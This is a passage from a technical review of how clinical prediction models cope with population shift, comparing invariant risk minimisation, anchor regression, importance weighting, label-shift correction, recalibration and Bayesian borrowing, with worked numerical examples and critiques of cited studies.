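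An empty output is a reasonable answer to which causes the data can establish, but it is useless for prediction. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, also object that this family of methods assumes no hidden confounding, needs exponentially many tests, and has poorly understood statistical power.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids testing sets of covariates. It trains a model f, such as a neural network, with a penalty on instability. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the practical version, which minimises

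Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ Σₑ [dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1]²

Here Rₑ is the average error in cohort e, and w is a number that multiplies every prediction. The derivative is zero if no small rescaling of the predictions would reduce the error in that cohort. The idea is that a model built on stable relations should need no rescaling in any cohort.

This condition is weak because it gives only one equation per cohort. In the two-hospital example, ordinary regression on the pooled data gives predictions that are 1/3 too high on average in one hospital and 1/3 too low in the other, but rescaling them would not improve them in either. The penalty is therefore zero, and IRM would return the same model as ordinary regression however large λ is.

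Tests on real data have also been discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared methods for handling new populations on seven datasets and found that none outperformed carefully tuned ordinary training. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because developers have no outcome data from the target population to tune on.

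Like stabilised regression, these methods can only detect instability that the training cohorts contain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) illustrates this with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is linked to the label. The link is reversed in one group of images, and the baseline methods did badly on that group but well on the others. Adding a second group with the reversed link brought the worst group's accuracy much closer to the median, whereas adding another group with the usual link did not solve the problem.

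### Anchor regression

Anchor regression is a compromise between ordinary regression and a causal model. It needs an anchor, a variable that records where differences between populations come from, such as the hospital or the year. With cohorts as the anchor, it chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + (γ − 1) Σₑ nₑ r̄ₑ²

The first sum is the squared error over all patients. In the second, nₑ is the number of patients in cohort e, and r̄ₑ is the cohort's mean residual, the average difference between actual and predicted outcomes. When γ is 1, the penalty disappears and the result is ordinary least squares. A larger γ increases the penalty for predictions that are too high or too low on average in any cohort. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, a standard technique for estimating causal effects.

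To calculate the estimate, the analyst centres the data, adds (√γ − 1) times the cohort's average to each patient's covariates and outcome, and then runs ordinary regression on the result. This multiplies the differences between cohort averages by √γ.

In the two-hospital example, the weight on the symptom score works out as 1/(2 + γ). These are the average squared errors in a hospital whose offset is 1 (as in training), 2 or 4:

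| γ | Weight on symptom score | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| No limit (X₁ only) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each finite γ gives the lowest error of the four at an offset of √γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove more generally that the penalised error, averaged over patients, equals the largest expected squared error across a set of shifted populations. Those populations differ in the same directions as the training cohorts do, by up to about √γ times as much. Minimising the penalised error therefore minimises the largest expected squared error in that set.

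The proof assumes that all relations are linear and that cohorts differ only by additive shifts, with the same slopes and amount of noise. It also assumes that nothing else in the model influences the anchor. Unlike instrumental variables regression, the method allows the anchor to affect the outcome or hidden variables directly, but the causal coefficients are then no longer recoverable. The method does not protect against kinds of shift that are absent from the training cohorts, or against changes in slopes.

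Causal coefficients often do not give the best predictions. In one of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples, a hidden factor raises both a covariate and the outcome. When the covariate shifts by 1.8 units, the true causal coefficient gives an average squared error of 5.0, compared with 4.7 for ordinary regression and 4.3 for anchor regression with γ = 5. The causal coefficient does worse because it does not use the information the covariate carries about the hidden factor. In a second example, the hidden factor itself shifts, and the causal coefficient does worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift.

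García Meixide and Ríos Insua criticise anchor regression because its penalty keeps the coefficients from converging to the causal ones. That matters for estimating causal effects, but much less for making accurate predictions.

### A test on nine intensive-care databases

The largest application so far, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026), covers 400,000 patients in nine databases from the United States, Europe and China. Its models predict creatinine (a marker of kidney function) 24 hours ahead, lactate 4 hours ahead, acute kidney injury within 48 hours and circulatory failure within 8 hours.

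The researchers trained on five of the six core databases and tested on the sixth, leaving out each one in turn. They used three other, more unusual databases only for testing: one from a Chinese children's hospital, one of patients with suspected infections at a Chinese hospital, and one from a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records. The anchor was the database each patient came from.

Londschien and colleagues also developed anchor boosting, which applies the same penalty to boosted decision trees. Each new tree is fitted to the gradient of the penalised loss, and its leaf values are then set to minimise that loss. The guarantee for linear models does not extend to trees. Trees do have a practical safeguard, because their predictions level off outside the range of the training data, while those of a linear model keep rising or falling.

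For creatinine, anchor boosting reduced the mean squared error by about 1% in four of the nine databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital. The linear version reduced it by 1% to 3% in three databases, including the children's hospital. Results for the other outcomes were similar but uneven, with no benefit in some databases.

These figures overstate what a developer could expect, because they are the best results over a range of γ values, chosen using the target's own outcomes. Without those outcomes, a developer would have to choose γ another way, such as leave-one-cohort-out validation on the core databases. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider reasonable for similar hospitals but too small for the three unusual ones.

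Setting γ from the expected size of the shift is no easier. In the linear models, the best γ fell about tenfold when the ordinary penalty on large coefficients was made ten times stronger, so it depends on that penalty as well as on the shift. Choosing the γ that does best in the worst database also fails, because some databases are much harder to predict than others for reasons unrelated to shift. The theory assumes equal noise in every database, but the differences in error between databases were far larger than any gain from the penalty.

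A gain of 1% can still be worth having. Londschien and colleagues calculated how many local patients a purely local model would need to match the imported one. For an older Boston database, the best anchor boosting model roughly doubled that number. For the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough even with the penalty, so the 3% gain there is less valuable than it looks. (The study also refits the imported models on local patients.)

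The penalty still helped when the anchor was a patient's diagnosis codes. Hospitals usually assign these at the end of a stay, which violates the assumption that nothing else influences the anchor. Because the penalty helped anyway, the method is more practical, but the result also suggests that the theory does not fully explain why it works. Peter Bühlmann, who helped develop anchor regression, is also an author of this study, so an independent replication would be useful.

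### Sixteen tasks where causal predictors lost

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the simplest form of the causal argument, which is to keep the causes of the outcome and drop all other covariates. They used 16 tabular prediction tasks, mostly from TableShift, and sorted the covariates in each task using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. "Causal" covariates almost certainly influence the outcome and are hard to explain as its effects. "Arguably causal" covariates also include any others that plausibly influence the outcome.

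| Task | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| Income | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Voting | 8 | 36 | 54 |
| Hospital readmission | 5 | 42 | 46 |
| Death in hospital | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |

For diabetes, the causal covariates were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Body mass index was only arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can also change a person's weight. High blood pressure counted as an effect of diabetes.

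In all 16 tasks, models that used all the covariates had the best accuracy in both the source and the target, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less from source to target than that of the causal models. Five tasks had covariates that were clearly effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal covariates improved accuracy in the target in all five.

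IRM and four related causal methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal covariates in the eight tasks where they could be run. ICP identified causes in only one of six tasks. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of covariates for each task, and almost none significantly outperformed the full set. The exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether students answer questions correctly. In that task, accuracy improved when the skill a question tested was left out, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

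The comparison puts the causal models at a disadvantage because their covariates contain so little information. In seven tasks they essentially predicted the most common outcome for everyone. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models with the arguably causal covariates lost about as much accuracy between source and target as the full models did, so the main problem with the strict selection may be missing information. The study measures only accuracy, so it cannot show which covariates give better-calibrated risks in a new population.

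### Why both results can be right

Anchor regression keeps every covariate and reduces the model's reliance on the unstable ones. Nastl and Hardt tested removing covariates and did not test anchor regression. Londschien and colleagues compared models fitted to the same covariates with and without the anchor regression penalty, so the gains they found are not evidence for using only causal covariates.

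The size of the shift matters too. The causal guarantee concerns the worst population that interventions could produce, whereas a benchmark measures performance only in the population it contains. In the room example, the model with the room would still have the better Brier score if the second hospital applied its own policy to fewer than about a third of patients and the first hospital's policy to the rest. Similarly, in Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal covariates gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong and confined to the effects of the outcome.

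Hidden variables are another reason to keep non-causal covariates. Reddy and colleagues prove that when hidden common causes shift, a model needs relations specific to each population, not only invariant ones. They also show that proxies for the hidden causes help. For example, grip strength may not itself affect a patient's risk of death, but it indicates frailty. A model that includes it can partly account for the higher risks in Population C, while strict causal selection would leave it out.

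*CAFE* (2026) offers some support for using causal knowledge as a preference instead of a filter. The system builds new covariates from existing ones, guided by an approximate causal graph. It kept 91% to 95% of its source performance when tested on US census data from other states and a later year. In two of the three shifts, covariates built by a system guided by correlations performed worse in the target population than the original covariates.

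### Choosing a remedy by the cause of the shift

Nastl and Hardt argue that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in ordinary tabular data, though they do not dispute the theory itself. They also argue that supporters of causal methods should now produce real benchmarks where those methods succeed.

Butler and colleagues defend a different use of causal reasoning. Their framework has four stages. Developers define the prediction task and the places where the model will be used, draw a graph of what influences what and where the shifts enter, check whether enough stable information remains, and then choose a remedy. The right remedy depends on how the shift arises, as three of their hypothetical cases illustrate:

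| Prediction | Source of the shift | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer from photographs | Clinics draw pen marks around suspicious areas in different ways | Edit the marks out, or train on several clinics so that the model ignores them |
| Severe dementia within two years | Clinics prescribe donepezil at different stages | Drop the prescription and keep a biomarker, or adjust for the new clinic's policy if its data are available |
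| Readmission with heart failure | Hospitals have different admission rules | Weight each patient by the inverse of their chance of admission |

The heart-failure case shows how admission alone can create a misleading predictor. In this example, asthma and heart failure are unrelated in the general population, but either can lead to admission. Patients without asthma therefore needed worse heart failure to get into a strict hospital, so a model trained there learns that asthma protects against readmission. This link would be weaker at a hospital with looser rules. The weights remove the link, but calculating them requires data on people who were not admitted.

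In the dementia case, neither the prescription nor the biomarker level causes the severe symptoms. Brain degeneration leads to all three. Butler and colleagues keep the biomarker because they expect its relation to the disease to be the same in every clinic. A strict causal selection would discard both covariates, so Nastl and Hardt's results do not count against Butler and colleagues' framework. The framework also lets developers keep an unstable predictor if the likely loss is small. They can estimate that loss with a stress test, such as recalculating the model's error under different prescribing policies.

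There is little evidence that the framework works. Butler and colleagues use only hypothetical cases, do not measure accuracy, and acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. Ploddi and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2023 and found only 18 papers on methods for building clinical models that transfer better, some of them causal. They note that these methods are rarely used in practice.

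Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical problems that could provide a fairer test. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and the other is predicting deaths in hospital before and after a change of record system. In both, developers could name the likely source of the shift and choose a remedy before seeing any outcomes from the target population.

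## Reweighting and recalibration for a known target population

A hospital that wants to adopt a model usually knows something about its own patients, such as their covariates, how often the outcome occurs, or the outcomes for a few hundred of them. Each kind of information allows a different correction. The right correction also depends on the kind of shift, because one that works for one kind can make predictions worse under another.

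### Weighting the source to match the target

Importance weighting needs only the target's covariates. Suppose that a share p(x) of the source population and q(x) of the target population have covariates x, and that the model's average loss among these patients is L(x). Its loss in the target is

Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × L(x)

The right-hand side averages over the source population, weighting each case by its importance weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). This requires that L(x) be the same in both populations, as it is under pure covariate shift, and that the source data include every kind of case found in the target. Developers can then train a model for the target using only source outcomes, by minimising Σ w(xᵢ) × lossᵢ instead of Σ lossᵢ.

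With the weights that make Population A resemble Population B (0.5 for mild cases and 3 for severe ones), a model that ignores severity predicts 0.8 × 0.5 × 10% + 0.2 × 3 × 50% = 34% for everyone instead of 18%. This is B's prevalence, and the Brier score in B improves from 0.250 to 0.224. The weights don't change the predictions of a model that uses severity, because cases of the same severity have the same weight, so the risk is still 10% among mild cases and 50% among severe ones.

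Developers can estimate the weights with a classifier that predicts which cohort a patient comes from:

w(x) = [P(target | x) / P(source | x)] × (number of source patients / number of target patients)

With 1,000 patients from A and 500 from B, there are 800 mild cases from A and 200 from B. The odds that a mild case comes from B are 200/800, or 0.25, and multiplying by 1,000/500 gives the weight of 0.5. For severe cases the odds are 300/200, or 1.5, and the same multiplication gives a weight of 3.

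Ploddi and colleagues describe studies that used penalised logistic regression or a random forest as the classifier. In a variant for credit scoring, developers use the classifier's probabilities to pick the validation cases most like the target, which helps them choose a model that suits it. Other methods, such as kernel mean matching, don't need a classifier. Kernel mean matching chooses the weights that minimise the MMD between the weighted source and the target.

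### What weighting costs

Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few cases dominate. The effective sample size measures this loss:

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

For 1,000 patients from A weighted to match B, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,000 = 500. This formula is approximate because it ignores the outcomes. The weighted patients estimate B's prevalence about as precisely as 430 patients from B would, because the heavily weighted severe cases also have the most variable outcomes.

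The loss of effective sample size can be much worse with many covariates. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that adding covariates never raises the effective sample size in large samples. In one of their examples, the source and target have d independent, normally distributed covariates, and each mean differs by λ standard deviations. The effective share of the sample is then exp(−dλ²). With λ = 0.5, 1,000 source patients count as about 780 with one covariate, 80 with ten and 7 with twenty. This happens even if only one covariate affects the outcome. In their simulations, decision trees trained on a million cases with exactly the right weights still got worse as irrelevant covariates were added.

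Maia Polo and Vicente also tested weighting on ten real datasets, seven of which they padded with random noise to give 32 covariates. They split each dataset so that the effective sample size was below 1%, and kept the splits where the shift did the most harm. Trees that used estimated weights and a few selected covariates did better than trees that used all the covariates, even when the trees with all the covariates had the weights that created the split. Small effective samples therefore seem to have been a bigger problem than errors in the weights. But they did not test the selected covariates without weights, so some of the improvement may come from having fewer covariates. Dropping covariates is also risky because a missing covariate can turn a covariate shift into a conditional one, as frailty does in Population C.

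Another option is to cap the weights, which makes estimates more precise but matches B less closely. With a cap of 1, severe cases from A count twice as much as mild ones instead of six times. The effective sample size rises from 500 to 900, but severe cases make up only 33% of the weighted sample, compared with 60% in B. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) prove in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that a well-chosen cap can make a model approach its best possible fit faster than the exact weights do.

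### When weights make no difference

Weights matter most for a misspecified model, because they determine where it fits best. Gogolashvili and colleagues trace this to a 2000 result by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. If we fit a straight line to a curve, weighting gives the best line for the target population. With enough data, ordinary training finds the right line without weights when the true relation is straight.

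They extend the result to kernel ridge regression, which can fit curves. As the data grow, the model approaches the best approximation it can represent, and the weights determine which population that approximation is best for. A flexible model can therefore still need weights, for example if it can only fit smooth curves and the true risk jumps at some threshold.

Dockès and colleagues trained simple and flexible models to predict who smokes, using records from 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, and tested the models on people of different ages. Weighting improved a linear model but made gradient boosting worse, because boosting had already learned the relation at all ages and the weights only added noise. Boosting also outperformed the linear model with or without a shift. Removing the effect of age from the covariates, another common approach, made predictions worse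 in every comparison.

The sepsis example in *Covariate shift* shows how much a flexible model can help without reweighting. The linear model's AUC fell from 0.59 in the source to 0.50 in the target, while a boosted model's fell from 0.60 to 0.58. In the target, 5.0% of patients had sepsis; the linear model predicted 3.0% on average and the boosted model 4.3%. Patients who go straight to intensive care are common in the target, and their risk is sharply higher. The linear model cannot fit this rise and gives these patients its lowest predictions.

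Reweighting sometimes helps flexible models, as it did the random forest in the employment experiment by Cai and colleagues. With limited data, even a flexible model may fit poorly where the source has few cases.

Developers can also add weighted source patients to a small target cohort whose outcomes are known. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, tried this with 166,394 Swedish patients who had survived a heart attack, 351 of whom had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days. Target patients had a weight of 1, and source patients had weights of up to 1. When the covariate distributions partly overlapped and the target cohort was too small to train a model on alone, the weighted model had a calibration slope of 0.98, the best of the methods tested. When there were enough target patients, a model trained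 on them alone had a slope of 0.95, slightly better than the weighted model's 0.92. These slopes come from resampling the development data, not from a new cohort.

### Where weights cannot help

Weights based on covariates cannot correct a conditional shift such as the one from A to C, where every weight equals 1. They also fail when the source and target covariates do not overlap. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a shift of four standard deviations in one covariate. Every source patient's weight fell to zero, so the weighted model did no better than one trained on the target patients alone. A trivial difference that identifies the cohort, such as a laboratory's choice of units, can also drive the weights to zero.

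A different set of weights can correct a conditional shift that comes from treatment policy, as when C's doctors do not prescribe a preventive drug that is routine in A. Boyer and colleagues show that developers can train a model for C on A's untreated patients, weighting each by the inverse of the probability that a similar patient goes untreated. If one in ten patients of some kind is untreated, each untreated patient of that kind gets a weight of 10. The weights have to account for everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and every kind of patient must have some chance of going untreated. The final model can use fewer covariates than the weights do, which helps if some covariates will be unavailable when doctors use it.

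### Correcting for a new outcome rate

Under label shift, developers can correct a calibrated model without retraining it. By Bayes' rule, if prevalence changes from π to π′, the odds for every patient change by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

If prevalence in A rises from 18% to 36%, the odds for each predicted risk are multiplied by 0.5625/0.2195 = 2.56. A risk of 10% has odds of 0.111, which become 0.285, or a risk of about 22%. A risk of 50% becomes about 72%.

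The correction is especially useful for models trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people. If 5% of the target population has the disease, a prediction of 50% from such a model becomes 5%. Dockès and colleagues point out that a small sample is often enough to estimate prevalence, and that the correction matters less when the covariates separate sick and healthy people clearly.

Under label shift, unlike covariate shift, a more flexible model still needs a correction, because it learns the source's P(Y|X) more accurately, and that relation is wrong in the target. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) demonstrates this in a simulation with one model that can fit the true relation and one that is too simple to do so. The more flexible model did equally well with and without weights under covariate shift, but leaving out the weights clearly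 increased the error of both models under label shift. The weights for label shift depend on the outcome. For the change from 18% to 36%, they are 2 for people with the outcome and 0.78 for people without it, and weighted training gives the same 22% and 72% as the formula.

The correction makes predictions worse if the outcome rate has changed for another reason. A's predictions are already right in B, and applying the formula with the prevalence of 34% would raise them to 21% and 70%. The average prediction would be 50%, and the Brier score would worsen from 0.186 to 0.215.

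### Estimating the outcome rate without outcomes

If label shift holds, developers can estimate the new prevalence from the target's covariates. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a method based on expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating unknown quantities in repeated steps:

1. Start with the source prevalence.
2. Correct every target patient's prediction for the current estimate of prevalence, using the formula above.
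3. Take the average of the corrected predictions as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example where prevalence in A rises to 36%, severe cases make up 28% of the patients. The estimate rises from 18% to 21%, then to 24%, and eventually settles at 36%.

Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced in 2018, uses the model's yes/no decisions instead of its probabilities. Suppose the model flags severe cases. In A, it flags 55.6% of people with the outcome and 12.2% of people without it, and under label shift these rates stay the same. If it flags 27.8% of the target patients, the prevalence is

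(27.8 − 12.2) / (55.6 − 12.2) = 36%

This method works even if the model is poorly calibrated, as long as the model flags people with and without the outcome at different rates, whereas EM needs calibrated probabilities.

Both methods are less precise than counting outcomes. With 1,000 target patients, the standard error of the 36% estimate is about 3.3 percentage points, even if the flagging rates are known exactly. Counting outcomes for about 215 patients would give the same precision without assuming label shift.

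When that assumption fails, the estimates can be far off. In B, where 60% of cases are severe, the black-box formula gives a prevalence of 110% and EM would settle at 100%, but the true prevalence is 34%. In C, the covariates have the same distribution as in A, so both methods would give 18%, although the true prevalence is 30%. A developer can tell that 110% is wrong because it is impossible, but the estimate for C looks reasonable.

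### Recalibrating with local outcomes

Recalibration adjusts a model's predictions to match local outcomes. The simplest version, an intercept update, adds the local calibration intercept to every prediction on the log-odds scale. In C, the update changes A's predictions from 10% and 50% to 20% and 69%, very close to the true risks.

The table compares the Brier scores of A's severity-based model after each correction. The first column of scores is for the label shift that raises A's prevalence to 36%.

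| Correction | Label shift to 36% | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Importance weights for severity | 0.205 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Label-shift formula, true prevalence known | 0.181 | 0.215 | 0.171 |
| Intercept update | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| Best possible with severity alone | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.170 |

The intercept update is safer than the label-shift formula because it compares the local outcome rate with the model's average prediction for local patients. In B both are 34%, so the update leaves the predictions unchanged. According to *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, adjusting the baseline risk in this way is often enough for a new setting.

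A second version, called logistic recalibration, also multiplies the log-odds by the local calibration slope. The COVID-19 model described earlier had an average slope of 0.50, so this would halve its log-odds. Predictions of 10% and 90% would become 25% and 75% before any change to the intercept.

Estimating the slope takes more data than estimating the intercept. With outcome data for 100 patients from C, about 30 of whom would have the outcome, the slope's standard error would be about 0.26. The true slope is 1.02, but the estimate could easily be from 0.5 to 1.5. Updating the slope would then probably do more harm than good, but updating the intercept, with a standard error of 0.24, would still be a clear improvement.

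Neither version can fix a model that ranks patients wrongly, because both keep the predictions in the same order unless the slope is negative. For example, recalibrating the infection model that used single rooms as a predictor improves its Brier score in the second hospital from 0.176 to 0.146, but dropping the room from the model gives 0.122. After recalibration, a mild case in a single room (true risk 4%) still gets a higher prediction than a severe case in a shared room (true risk 56%). When the effects of individual predictors change, developers have to remove those predictors or re-estimate their effects, which takes more local data.

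### Evidence on recalibration

Elayan and colleagues (2026) summarise several studies in which recalibration worked well. APACHE III-j, a US model of deaths in intensive care, predicted more than twice the actual mortality in Japan, and recalibration with Japanese data made it more accurate. EuroSCORE II, a later version of the heart-surgery model, overestimated mortality in the Netherlands, and logistic recalibration outperformed all the other updates tested. In a study of severe pain after surgery, simple recalibration improved calibration about as much as more extensive revisions. The comparisons with larger updates are the most informative, because updating a model with data from the test population almost always improves its calibration somewhat.

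Their own study is a more systematic comparison across 2,592 simulated scenarios. Each model had 3 to 14 predictors, and an unmeasured factor also influenced the outcome. The table shows the results when the covariates, the outcome rate and the effect of one predictor all differed between source and target. A quarter of the patients came from the target, just enough by a standard sample-size rule to develop a model on them alone. The ranges cover 95% of 200 repetitions, and the ideal slope is 1.

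| Method | Median calibration slope | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Target patients only | 0.73 | 0.54–0.95 |
| All patients, then intercept update | 0.75 | 0.67–0.83 |
| All patients, then intercept and slope update | 0.95 | 0.72–1.24 |
| Weighted source patients, with a separate intercept for the target | 0.81 | 0.69–0.93 |

Elayan and colleagues (2026) recommend weighting when the type of shift is unknown, because its results were consistent across scenarios. They advise caution about updating the slope because its results vary so much. In this scenario, however, the whole range for weighting was below 1, so it was consistently wrong. The slope update varied more but was usually closer to 1, an advantage that depends on having enough target patients. The target-only model was a logistic regression without a penalty, so some of its poor calibration came from overfitting that a penalty would have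 reduced.

When only the outcome rate differed, intercept updates did about as well as when there was no shift. When only the effect of one predictor differed, the median slope after intercept updates fell to 0.81 for models trained on all patients and 0.75 for models trained on source patients alone. Elayan and colleagues (2026) also tried adding the outcome to the weighting classifier instead of adjusting the intercept. This gave worse results when the outcome rate or the predictor's effect differed, and predictions were too high on average.

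They then applied the methods to the Swedish heart-attack registry, with the 6,718 patients from Lund as the target and 159,903 patients from other centres as the source. Updating the slope gave an estimated calibration slope close to 1, but with wide uncertainty. If Lund's patients had the registry's overall rate of 0.21%, only about 14 of them would have had a cardiac arrest, which is very few for estimating a slope. Swedish centres also treat similar patients in similar ways, so this is a mild test of the methods.

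### Weighting towards a meta-analysis

Sometimes a developer does not know where a model will be used but has published summaries of the wider patient population. Bertsimas and colleagues tested whether weighting towards such a summary would improve calibration across their liver-surgery cohorts. They took recurrence figures from a meta-analysis and used them in four steps:

1. Train a model in one cohort and predict each patient's five-year risk of recurrence.
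2. Sort the patients into eight bands by predicted risk and calculate the share in each.
3. Simulate a normal distribution of risk with the mean and standard deviation of recurrence from the meta-analysis, and calculate the share that falls in each band.
4. Give each patient a weight equal to the simulated share for their band divided by the actual share, then train the model again with these weights.

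They call this a concept weight and say it fully corrects a pure conditional shift. A second version, the joint weight, also multiplies by an estimated ratio of covariate frequencies. It tended to do worse, probably because the published covariate summaries were incomplete and inconsistent.

Among patients who had surgery alone, at least one version improved average calibration in the other cohorts for three of the five training cohorts. Among those who also had chemotherapy, the concept weight did so for four of the five. The improvements ranged from about 5% to more than 50% and were largest for models that had been worst calibrated. On pooled data from the other cohorts, the weighted models were significantly better calibrated (p = 0.037). Weighting hardly changed discrimination.

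The p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. It matches a two-sided test that treats the ten training cohorts as independent, but four hospitals supplied two cohorts each, and the pooled test sets share most of their patients. The cohort counts are weak evidence too, because at least four of five cohorts would improve 19% of the time if weighting had no effect and each result were a coin toss. Three of five is even weaker evidence, because either version could count as a success.

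The paper's claim to correct conditional shift is also wrong. Its formula defines the weight as a ratio of outcome probabilities given the covariates, but the procedure weights patients by their band of predicted risk, which depends only on the covariates. Two patients with the same covariates therefore get the same weight even if the cancer returned in only one of them, so weighting cannot change the recurrence rate among such patients.

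For example, suppose a developer in population A learns from a meta-analysis that the outcome rate elsewhere is 30%, as it is in C. Weighting mild cases by 0.625 and severe ones by 2.5 would raise A's weighted prevalence to 30% by making half of the cases severe. But a model that uses severity would still predict 10% for mild cases and 50% for severe ones, when the true risks in C are 20% and 70%. Shifting the model's predictions so that they average 30% in A uses the same published figure and gives 20% and 69%. This shift would be a mistake if the rate were higher because more cases were severe, as in B. The study does not compare weighting with this simpler adjustment.

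The normal distribution in step 3 is another weak point. The method needs the spread of predicted risks among patients, but the standard deviation of recurrence measures something different, whether it describes variation between studies or between individual outcomes.

Weighting could still have improved calibration in other ways. The reported averages come from tree-based models, whose final groups often mix patients with different risks. Giving more weight to the high-risk patients in a group raises the group's prediction, much as weighting raises the prediction of a model that ignores severity from 18% to 34%. This would move average predictions towards the meta-analysis rate and help in cohorts with similar rates, but only if the model was too coarse to separate patients by risk. Some of the differences between the cohorts may also be covariate shift, which such weights can partly correct.

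## How Bayesian borrowing works

A hospital that has recently started recording outcomes has only a small cohort of its own, so its estimates are noisy. A large cohort from elsewhere gives precise estimates, but they may be wrong for local patients. Suppose 15 of 50 local patients had a complication, compared with 50 of 500 patients at an external hospital. The local estimate is 30%, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and the external estimate is 10%, with a standard error of 1.3 points.

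Borrowing means using the external data to help estimate the local risk, with a weight that reflects how similar the two populations are. Too little weight wastes information, while too much can cause negative transfer, in which the estimate is worse than one based on local data alone.

Bayesian methods set this weight through a prior, a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the local data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the observed local data at each possible value of that quantity. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is the updated distribution for the quantity. In borrowing, the prior comes from the external data, and the main methods differ in how they discount those data.

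### Discounting the external data

The power prior raises the likelihood of the source data to a power a between 0 and 1:

prior(θ) ∝ L(θ; source data)^a × π₀(θ)

Here θ is the local risk and π₀ is a vague starting prior. A power of 0.1 makes each external patient count as a tenth of a patient. If π₀ carries no information, the estimated risk is

(15 + 50a) / (50 + 500a)

| Power a | External patients, as counted | Estimated risk | 95% interval |
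|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 18–43% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 20% | 13–28% |
| 1 | 500 | 12% | 9–15% |

At a power of 0.1, the two cohorts count equally and the estimate is halfway between their rates. The interval is narrower than without borrowing but no longer contains 30%, so if that is the true local risk, borrowing has made the hospital more confident in a less accurate estimate.

Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* that a fixed power also lets a very large source outweigh the local data. With 50,000 external patients and the same 10% rate, a power of 0.1 gives an estimate of 10.2%.

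Analysts who do not want to choose the power a can give it a prior and estimate it along with the risk. This version, the normalised power prior, includes a constant that has to be recalculated for each value of a. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) explain in *From priors to performance* that leaving out the constant makes the prior on a depend on the source data, so a prior meant to be neutral may not be. Without the constant, the answer would also depend on whether someone entered the external outcomes one by one or as a total, even though both forms give the same information about the risk.

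### Allowing the populations to differ

The power prior assumes that both populations have the same risk, and discounts the source in case they do not. The commensurate prior models the difference directly by centring the target parameter on the source parameter:

θ_T ~ N(θ_S, 1/τ)

In this example, θ is the log-odds of the complication, and τ is the precision, or 1 divided by the variance, of the difference between the populations. A very large τ amounts to pooling the cohorts, and a τ near zero to using only local data. With τ = 4, the typical difference in log-odds is 0.5 and the estimated risk is about 23%. With τ = 1, the typical difference is 1 and the estimate is about 28%. The first estimate would still be 23% with 50,000 external patients, because even knowing the external risk exactly would not tell us how far the local risk is from it.

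Analysts usually learn τ from the data, which requires a prior on τ. Chen and colleagues use a prior with a narrow peak near 200, where the populations are almost identical, and a broad part, mostly below 3, that allows large differences. They warn that these defaults need checking for each problem, because the meaning of τ depends on the units of the covariate and the form of the model.

A hierarchical prior, also called a meta-analytic-predictive prior, uses several source cohorts. As in a random-effects meta-analysis, it treats their parameters and the target's as draws from a common normal distribution, here with standard deviation ν. If ν is known, the prior for the target is

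θ_T ~ N(Σwₕxₕ / Σwₕ, 1/Σwₕ + ν²), with wₕ = 1/(σₕ² + ν²)

where xₕ is the estimate from cohort h and σₕ is its standard error. Suppose that three external cohorts of 500 patients have risks of 10%, 20% and 30%. Then ν is about 0.67 on the log-odds scale, and the prior places the local risk between 5% and 51%. Because the cohorts disagree so much, their 1,500 patients tell the hospital about as much as 11 local patients would.

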